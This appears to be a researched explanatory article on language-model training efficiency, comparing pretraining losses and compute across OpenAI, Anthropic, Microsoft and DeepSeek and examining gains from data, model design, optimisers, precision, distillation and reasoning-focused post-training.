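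Llama 4 Scout is an example of a base model that did badly for its size. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, yet its perplexity is higher than that of Llama 3.2 3B. Taylor and McCoy fitted a line to the 13 models in their set that use all their parameters for every token:

ln(adjusted perplexity) ≈ 2.48 − 0.296 × ln(parameters in billions)

The line predicts a perplexity of about 5.2 for a model with 17 billion parameters. Scout's perplexity was 8.8, which the line predicts for a model with 2.8 billion. Meta used more compute on Scout than on Llama 3.2 3B and got a worse result, unless it trained Scout on less than a fifth as many tokens. Taylor and McCoy also ran a 16-bit version of Scout and got almost the same value, so compressing the model to 8 bits didn't cause the problem. It's still possible that their software ran the new model design incorrectly.

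The benchmark's main weakness is that it uses Wikipedia text, which is public and almost certainly in the training data of all these models. Larger models can memorise more of it, which may have helped DeepSeek V2, with 236 billion total parameters. A model trained on relatively more code and mathematics will also score worse on encyclopedia articles, even if it is better at most things customers want.

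### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's log-perplexities on November 22, 2026, in a post titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that the company held out of training. Pachocki reported results on code because OpenAI now relies on them most to judge its pretraining progress.

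His post gives values for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems for OpenAI. IT之家 reports that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with four more values and each model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The positions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from thezvi's description of OpenAI's chart.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
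|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 | |
| GPT-5.5 | close to GPT-4.5 | |
| Model behind the mathematical results | about 0.76 | |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but its base model was hardly better at predicting OpenAI's code. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.2, scores 150. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 show a similar contrast, with GPT-4.5 at about 137 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. In thezvi's reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

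OpenAI's pretraining methods may have improved even though the loss stayed flat. A lab with a higher compute multiplier can train a better base model for the same money or an equally good one for less. OpenAI may have chosen to spend less on training models that it had to run for hundreds of millions of users. The loss figures alone don't show how much compute each base model took.

The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and then dropped quickly during 2026. Pachocki attributes most of this drop to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI systems automating the work. He says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

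### How far to trust the curve

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the company corrected for this. If the newer tokenizer produces, say, 5 percent fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4's 0.91 would correspond to about 0.96 on the newer scale, and the fall to GPT-4o's 0.904 would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. The apparent lack of improvement between those two models could be an artefact of the tokenizer change. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 wouldn't be affected, since all three came after the change.

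The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the concern that the curve's shape comes from how it was measured. This seems unlikely to thezvi, who still notes that OpenAI has admitted to having little held-out data. With a small test set, a difference of 0.002 is meaningless, and measurement error could change larger differences too.

It is also hard to say how much a given drop in loss is worth, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the limits of his measure. It corresponds to E in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. At the best split between parameters and tokens, the compute needed to go from loss L_1 to a lower loss L_2 with the same method grows by a factor of

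((L_1 − E) / (L_2 − E))^((α + β)/(αβ))

The values fitted to general text, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, make the exponent about 6.5. These values may not hold for OpenAI's code, but they show how much the required compute depends on the floor. Going from 0.829 to 0.819 would take 1.2 times the compute if the floor is 0.5 and 1.7 times if it is 0.7.

The same formula gives some support to the tokenizer concern. Estimates of chips and training time suggest that OpenAI used at least 5.7 times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4. That should have lowered the loss from 0.91 to 0.81 with a floor of 0.5, or to 0.86 with a floor of 0.7. The reported value is 0.876, which is higher than both. If GPT-4's loss was 0.96 on the newer scale, the expected values become 0.85 and 0.90, with 0.876 in between. This is only weak evidence, because poor training of GPT-4.5 or a different exponent for code would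 also explain the shortfall.

The test is also limited by its use of code. Pachocki himself says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general capability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The same problem affects comparisons between labs, because a lab that puts more code into pretraining will do better on this test without having a better base model for other purposes. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on OpenAI's own code if they trained on other parts of it.

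### Microsoft's model on OpenAI's test

The closest thing to a controlled comparison between labs comes from Microsoft, which tested its new base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's evaluation data with OpenAI's permission. According to Suleyman, as quoted by thezvi, the model had a loss of 0.819, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. But Suleyman didn't give Sol's exact loss, and even a gap of 0.01 might correspond to a 1.2 to 1.7 times difference in compute.

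Microsoft hasn't given a total for the training compute, but its hardware figures allow an estimate. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) calls the model MAI-Base-2 and reports that Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors for 38 days in August and September 2026. Each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, the total is

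16,000 × (3.28 × 10^6) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Training compute would be about 10^26 FLOP if Microsoft trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, so 5 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 110 trillion training tokens, compared with 30 trillion for the previous generation, MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI, 2026). If the new model also trained on 30 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives only 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the chips would have run at 11 percent of their 16-bit peak. Training compute was probably between 1.4 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

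No comparable compute estimate exists for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison controls for the test and the tokenizer but not for compute. Microsoft may have matched Sol's base model with half as much compute or twice as much.

A comparison with GPT-4.5 gives better evidence about efficiency. OpenAI probably used between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP for that model, which got a loss of 0.876 on OpenAI's own code. Microsoft got 0.819 on the same code, probably with less compute. Reaching that loss with OpenAI's older method would have taken about 3 times as much compute if the loss floor is 0.5, and about 13 times as much if it is 0.7. If the floor is in this range, Microsoft's method was at least three times as efficient on this text. But Microsoft finished its model about 19 months after GPT-4.5 came out, so the gap reflects progress over time more than a difference between the companies. Some of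 the gap may also come from a greater share of code in Microsoft's training data.

Microsoft makes a stronger claim, this time against a current rival. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports the company's claim that its model's pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient, measured in FLOP, as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. DeepSeek's model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. These figures imply about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so Microsoft would need 0.8 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to match DeepSeek's model. That would be a very large difference between two base models from the same year, but the claim comes from Microsoft alone, and the wide range suggests that the saving depends heavily on the choice of test.

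MAI-Base-2 also cannot yet show whether similar base models lead to similar products. Microsoft was still working on post-training in mid-October and had compared the model only with open-weight models, in internal tests. If the finished version falls well short of GPT-5.6 Sol on broad benchmarks, that will be good evidence of a gap in post-training.

Microsoft's work is also only partly independent of OpenAI's. The company presents its models as built from scratch. Its earlier model, MAI-Thinking-1, was trained on publicly available and licensed text written by humans, and Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) says that the company used no distillation for it. These statements don't cover the newer model, though Microsoft is unlikely to have abandoned the policy within a few months. But Microsoft also owns shares in OpenAI, is its main cloud partner and holds a licence to the intellectual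 property in its models and products until 2032. Exame doesn't say whether Microsoft's pretraining team drew on that licence. The near tie with Sol is therefore weak evidence that labs without such access would train equally good base models.

### What Anthropic's losses add

Kaplan's reply included the loss curves of successive Claude models, which show the same pattern as OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical pretraining losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Pachocki also names this as a limit of his measure, since step-by-step reasoning adds a lot of capability without lowering perplexity at all.

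The levels of the two companies' loss curves can't be compared without testing Claude and GPT on the same text and converting the losses to bits per byte. Anthropic has its own tokenizer, and Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's evaluation data a special case. Even the size of a drop in loss is hard to compare, because the two test sets probably have different minimum achievable losses.

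The timing of changes is easier to compare. In his reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov reads the loss of Claude Opus 5.5 as a sign that Anthropic had new pretraining methods in 2026, which he thinks increased effective compute about threefold. The loss of OpenAI's models also began to fall quickly that year. If he is right, both companies improved their base models at about the same time, after a period in which most of their visible progress came from post-training. The threefold figure is an outsider's guess from a chart, and he can't observe how much compute Anthropic used for each point.

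The losses also help explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's narrow lead over GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Claude 3.6 Sonnet's base model was as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by Anthropic's measure, yet Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored below GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index. Anthropic therefore took the lead through changes made after pretraining, unless it improved the base model in a way that doesn't affect the loss. It is still unknown whether Anthropic's base model was also unusually good for its compute, because neither company has published both models' losses on the same text.

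## How much can data and model design explain?

When two labs spend the same compute on pretraining and one gets a better base model, it probably had better data, a better model design or a better training procedure. Researchers can measure these effects by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. In these experiments, better data has cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of up to 12, while most single design changes have cut it by a factor of 2 or less. Nearly all the experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and the savings partly overlap when a lab combines them.

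### Same compute, different data

Training takes as many operations on a token of spam as on a token from a textbook, so removing poor text leaves more compute for text worth learning from. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a competition based on this idea. Participants select training data from a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, or mix in their own sources. They train a model at one of five scales, from 412 million parameters and 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP to 6.9 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The training code and settings are fixed at each scale, so differences in scores on the 53 test tasks come from the data.

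The researchers ran 416 experiments and found that the most important step was filtering with a small classifier, which scores each document by how closely it resembles chosen examples of good text. Depending on the details of the filter, a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 35 and 44 percent on MMLU. A very simple classifier worked best, and human quality ratings were of little use for choosing training text.

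With the final dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64 percent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times the compute. Better data explains only part of the difference in compute, because Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, long after extra tokens had stopped helping much. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law can roughly correct for this. If both labs had split their compute ideally between parameters and tokens, Meta would have needed only about 4 times as much as the other lab to reach the losses the law predicts for these two models.

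In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared data with model design directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public dataset, and trained small models with combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset was worth a factor of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe a factor of 3.7.

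The factor of 12 depends on the test. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older web dataset because such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The factor is also likely to be smaller for frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that large models have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text without much harm.

Strict filtering also leaves less text. Li and colleagues' dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6 percent of the pool. A developer training on 45 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for one of its 2026 models, would have to go through it about 12 times. A model learns less from text it has already seen, and Patel and Han write that dozens of passes over a small, clean dataset work less well than training on a larger one of lower average quality. The best filter for a small run can therefore be too strict for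 a large one. Li and colleagues found that datasets rank similarly for models with 400 million and 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.84, but the size of the gain could still change with model size.

Labs can add to their training text with synthetic data, which a model writes or rewrites. The model can turn a messy web page into a clear explanation, or produce exercises with worked solutions, so that a model trained on the result learns something the developer wants from more of the tokens. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* presents the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that such data accounts for much of the recent gain in efficiency, with Microsoft's phi models as an example. Epoch AI isn't fully convinced, because some studies that try to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still find very fast progress. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data,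 so their factor of 12 comes almost entirely from better selection of existing web text.

The order of the data can matter too. In mid-training, a developer changes the data mix near the end of pretraining, usually towards mathematics, code and other high-quality text. The learning rate is falling by then, so later training does less to overwrite what the model learns from this text. The developer also doesn't have to repeat a scarce source throughout the run. NVIDIA changed its mix after 9 trillion of 10 trillion tokens in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), but that experiment was about number formats and doesn't show how much the new mix helped.

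### Distillation

Ordinary training text shows a model one correct next token at each position. In distillation, a teacher model can supply its probability for every possible token, so the student model also learns which alternatives were nearly as good. If those probabilities are unavailable, the developer can train the student on text the teacher wrote. Both methods give the student more useful information per token than ordinary web text does.

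Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. Counting only its own training compute, DistilBERT was more than 30 times as efficient as BERT. But it needed BERT as a teacher, and training both took about 103 percent of BERT's compute. A lab starting from nothing would have saved no training compute, though the resulting model would have taken less compute to run.

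DeepSeek's published figure for training compute has a similar gap. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, of which post-training took only 5,000. Post-training used reasoning examples generated by R1, another DeepSeek model, but the total covers only V3's own training and so leaves out the compute used for R1.

For its next generation, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. It then combined them through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teachers' probabilities at each token. Training minimises the reverse KL divergence:

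Σ p_S(x) × ln(p_S(x) / p_T(x))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x, where p_S is the student's probability and p_T is the teacher's. It is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a low one, so training corrects the mistakes the student makes. A compute figure based on V4's parameters and pretraining tokens leaves out the compute used for all the specialists.

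### Changes to the model and the training procedure

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can store more than a dense model without needing more operations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate from earlier comparisons that this reduces training compute by at most about a factor of 2. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports reductions of more than a factor of 6 for some designs. In its formula, the saving grows as a power of the compute budget when the share of active parameters is fixed. The paper uses the formula to predict savings at 10^22 FLOP, which is still thousands of times less than a frontier run. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants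 in the scaling law and not its exponents. Under those conditions, the saving would grow little with scale, if at all.

The 6ND rule leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. This omission is reasonable for short texts. Based on DeepSeek-V3's published dimensions, attention adds about 14 percent to 6ND at the model's training length of about 4,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, the same design would add more than twice 6ND. Sparse attention reduces this by comparing each token with only a selection of earlier ones, and DeepSeek used it to train a later model on 64,000-token sequences, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Most of the published savings apply when the model is in use. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token as V3.2. Such changes help a lab train on long tasks and serve customers cheaply, but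 they do little to raise the score a model gets from a given amount of ordinary pretraining.

AdamW, long the standard optimiser, scales each parameter's update using that parameter's past gradients. Muon updates a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate. *Muon* (2025) found that Muon reached a given loss with 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute, and that the saving grew slightly with model size. In small mixture-of-experts models, *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured a smaller compute saving for Muon, a factor of 1.55, and a factor of 2.01 for a modified version. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained with Muon.

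Muon also takes longer per step, and the 6ND rule ignores the optimiser's own arithmetic. In the small experiments in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), the Muon step took over half the training time, and AdamW did better on language for the same training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a similar problem in image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. The extra arithmetic should matter less in large language-model training runs, because the optimiser runs once per batch and a batch can contain many millions of tokens. DeepSeek-V3's batches reached about 63 million.

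Low-precision training saves chip time but adds rounding error. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (about 7 × 10^23 FLOP), mostly with 4-bit numbers, and its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout training.

Results with 4-bit numbers depend heavily on the recipe. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. The final loss was 2.365 with 16-bit numbers, and between 2.385 and 2.519 with ten recipes that used mostly 4-bit numbers. Using the loss floor of 1.69 and the exponent of 6.5 from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, matching the 16-bit loss would take about 1.2 times the compute with the best recipe and 3.8 times with the worst. If 4-bit operations are four times as fast as 16-bit ones, the best recipe keeps most of the gain in speed and the worst loses nearly all of it. The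 best recipe kept the last four blocks of the model in 16-bit. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) also found that some layers need higher precision, in models of 8 and 30 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a lab matching a rival's base model with much less compute. Its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25, between 11 and 12 times as much. The DeepSeek-V3 estimate is consistent with the 2.664 million H800 chip-hours that pretraining took, which implies about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, or a third of the 16-bit peak.

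DeepSeek tested the base models itself, with the same settings for each. The reasoning examples from R1 don't affect this comparison, because DeepSeek used them only in post-training.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| The Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |
| MMLU | 87.1 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
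| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 40.0 | 41.5 | 33.2 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 |

V3 is far ahead in mathematics and programming, but slightly behind at predicting the mostly English text of The Pile, where its loss is 1.1 percent higher. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, V3 would need about 2.6 times as much compute to close that gap. So DeepSeek's multiplier for predicting this kind of text is only about 4 or 5. This figure is rough because the formula's constants come from dense models trained on other data.

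The mixture-of-experts design probably accounts for a factor of about 2, and perhaps more, since V3 uses only about one parameter in 18 for each token. DeepSeek's other design changes had little effect on loss. Training a smaller test model to predict two tokens ahead, as V3 was trained to do, lowered its bits per byte on The Pile from 0.658 to 0.657, although its HumanEval score rose from 44.5 to 53.7. A new way of spreading tokens evenly over the experts lowered bits per byte from 0.656 to 0.652. Compressed attention mainly saves memory when the model is in use, and 8-bit training saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

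Data is the most likely reason for V3's larger advantage on benchmarks. DeepSeek trained V3 on a larger share of mathematics and code than it used for V2. Benchmark scores can diverge widely from text prediction. For example, Qwen2.5-72B is much worse than Llama at predicting The Pile but scores higher on MMLU and MATH. Training data that suits the tests could produce this pattern without making the model better at everything.

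V3 also came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, five months of progress gives a factor of 1.6. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10 a year, it gives 2.6. Progress over time consists of changes such as better data and new designs, so this factor overlaps with the others and shouldn't be multiplied with them. DeepSeek had already used the mixture-of-experts design and compressed attention in V2, which came out before Llama 3.1.

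*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations used in V3, only five of which DeepSeek developed itself. An 11-fold difference in compute can therefore arise between two labs even if most of the better lab's methods are public.

### DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek published the same figures for its 2026 models, so the calculation can be repeated within one lab.

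| Base model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the 6ND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash's base model beats the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. V4-Flash took about a quarter less training compute than the original V3, so the multiplier is at least 1.3. It could be much higher, because V4-Flash is also the better model. V4-Flash used the Muon optimizer, a new attention design, new connections between layers and more than twice as many training tokens, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.

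V4.1-Flash performs about as well as V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with 2.2 times less training compute, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that it does 5 to 10 percent better on held-out tests. The compute figure assumes that 16 billion parameters were active per token in pretraining. The model activates that many when it writes and 8 billion when it reads a prompt, but the higher number should apply to pretraining because the model has to predict every token. If the average was lower, the saving was larger. DeepSeek attributes part of the gain to better training data. The model also has 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory, which adds capacity with very little computation.

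### Gains that grow with scale

The multipliers for data, optimisers and mixture-of-experts designs come mostly from experiments on small models. A multiplier holds at every scale only if the losses of the two methods being compared fall at the same rate as compute increases. If one method's loss falls faster, its advantage grows with the size of the run.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated from historical models. They took a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters and undid one improvement at a time. A newer activation function improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, better placement of a normalisation step by 1.87, and switching from an older optimiser to AdamW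 by 1.67. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, together improved efficiency by a factor of less than 10.

They then trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million and fitted

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

to each design, where 1.9 is the estimated loss floor. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time its compute increases tenfold. A version without four of the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements save about the same share of compute at any scale.

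The total gain is a factor of 3,360 when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this comes from the switch to Transformers and the newer split of compute between parameters and tokens. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and the result is very sensitive to the exponents. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent gives totals from 485 to 35,860, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

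*Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered changing exponents and found their effect negligible. The two studies are hard to reconcile using historical data alone. The compute of notable models grew about fourfold each year, so a gain that depends on compute looks much like one that depends on the date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looking for them. If budgets had stayed flat, they might have found more methods that help at any size.

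The switch to Transformers can't explain differences between today's leading labs, since they all made it. A comparison between labs should use the rival's current method as the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over dense Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

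Small experiments may understate the value of a mixture-of-experts design to a frontier lab and overstate the value of strict filtering. They also miss changes that mainly help keep a large run stable, which Patel and Han consider the most important contribution of model research. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train, counting only the experiments in the original papers. Only some of those papers include large-scale tests.

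### Can the multipliers be multiplied?

Multiplying published factors gives too high a total in every case where researchers also measured the combination:

| Changes combined | Product of separate factors | Measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Four later improvements to the Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 |
| Data and training recipes, 2019 to 2025 | 44 | 15 |

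The last row follows from Patel and Han's figures. Their joint gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to a factor of 15 over six years, only slightly more than the 12 they found for data alone. They also report that data and recipe contribute almost independently to benchmark scores, and that adding the two effects explains 88 percent of the variation. The compute multipliers may still depend on each other, so the direct measurement of the joint gain is the better guide.

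Techniques that solve the same problem have overlapping benefits. A better optimiser and a better-placed normalisation step can both make training more stable, so a lab that has one gains less from the other. Testing a part by removing it from a finished system also exaggerates its value, because developers chose the other parts to work with it. Published factors also measure different things. The factor of 2 for Muon is a reduction in the operations needed to reach a given loss, the factor of 2 for 8-bit training is a reduction in chip time, and the factor of 12 for data is a reduction in the operations needed to reach a given score on easy benchmarks.

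A cautious estimate of the combined gain should be lower than the product of the separate gains, because in the two larger cases in the table, the measured gain was about that product raised to the power of 0.7. If one lab has a mixture-of-experts design worth a factor of 2, Muon worth 1.55 and data worth 3, and its rival has none of these, the product is 9.3, and the same adjustment would reduce it to about 5. That would cover the smallest plausible compute gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, a factor of 3. But the exponent comes from models thousands of times smaller than these, and neither Anthropic nor xAI has published enough about its methods to show which of these advantages it had.

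## How much comes from post-training and reasoning effort?

Better data and model design improve the base model, but a finished model's capability also depends on its post-training and its reasoning effort, the amount of computation it uses to answer. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods of late 2024 let labs match a given model with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. This tenfold reduction is as large as most of the gaps between labs. Labs can also differ in how efficiently they post-train, so two labs can use the same compute for reinforcement learning and get different results.

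### From base model to reasoning model

A base model can often solve a hard problem, but not reliably. Developers make it more reliable with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or code with automatic tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as r = 1 if the checker accepts the final answer and r = 0 if it doesn't. Training maximises the average reward over the problems.

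In a typical setup, the model writes 16 answers to each problem and the checker marks them. In GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek, answer i then gets the weight

(r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Answers that work through a problem in steps and check the result tend to be right more often, so training makes them more common without anyone having to show the model how to reason.

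The 6ND rule counts only pretraining tokens, so it omits post-training. This hardly mattered until late 2024. According to Epoch AI, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so the omission was about one percent of the total. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining. If a lab uses the same amount of compute for both stages, counting only pretraining gives half the true total.

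Chip-hours of pretraining and post-training aren't equivalent either. Most runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 80 chips, 64 of which only generated answers. Models generate answers one token at a time, usually at much lower utilisation than in pretraining.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, yet GPT-5 scores about 13 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

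Epoch AI's explanation is that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and far cheaper because post-training was so small. It illustrates the saving with round numbers for two ways of reaching the same performance:

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
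| Smaller model with reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The total falls by a factor of about 9. These aren't OpenAI's actual costs, and in the same article Epoch AI suggests GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which it estimates cost about $500 million.

OpenAI could have applied reasoning methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. This kind of post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model because it has to generate so many answers. OpenAI would also have had to design many suitable tasks and collect a lot of data. The same shortages of time, tasks and data explain why it didn't scale up post-training on a smaller model enough to match GPT-4.5's total training compute.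 A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

A much larger pretraining run was hardly possible that year. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

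The claim that GPT-5 used less compute is better supported than the factor of 10. Epoch AI calls the factor a rough estimate from limited data and says it depends on the benchmark. On a broad index, the factor may be too low. OpenAI's o1 scores 14 points above GPT-4o although their base models have about the same loss, while among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, ten times the compute added at most 10 points. But o1 also uses much more computation per answer, so only part of the 14-point gap would remain if both models had to answer equally briefly.

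The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It also says a larger model may have written some of GPT-5's training data.

### Did GPT-6 return to larger runs?

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training could not substitute for pretraining at low compute for long. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at one percent of pretraining compute catches up in eight months, and scaling it further then takes as much compute as scaling pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise said in early 2025 that they expected to sustain their growth in reinforcement learning for no more than one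 or two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

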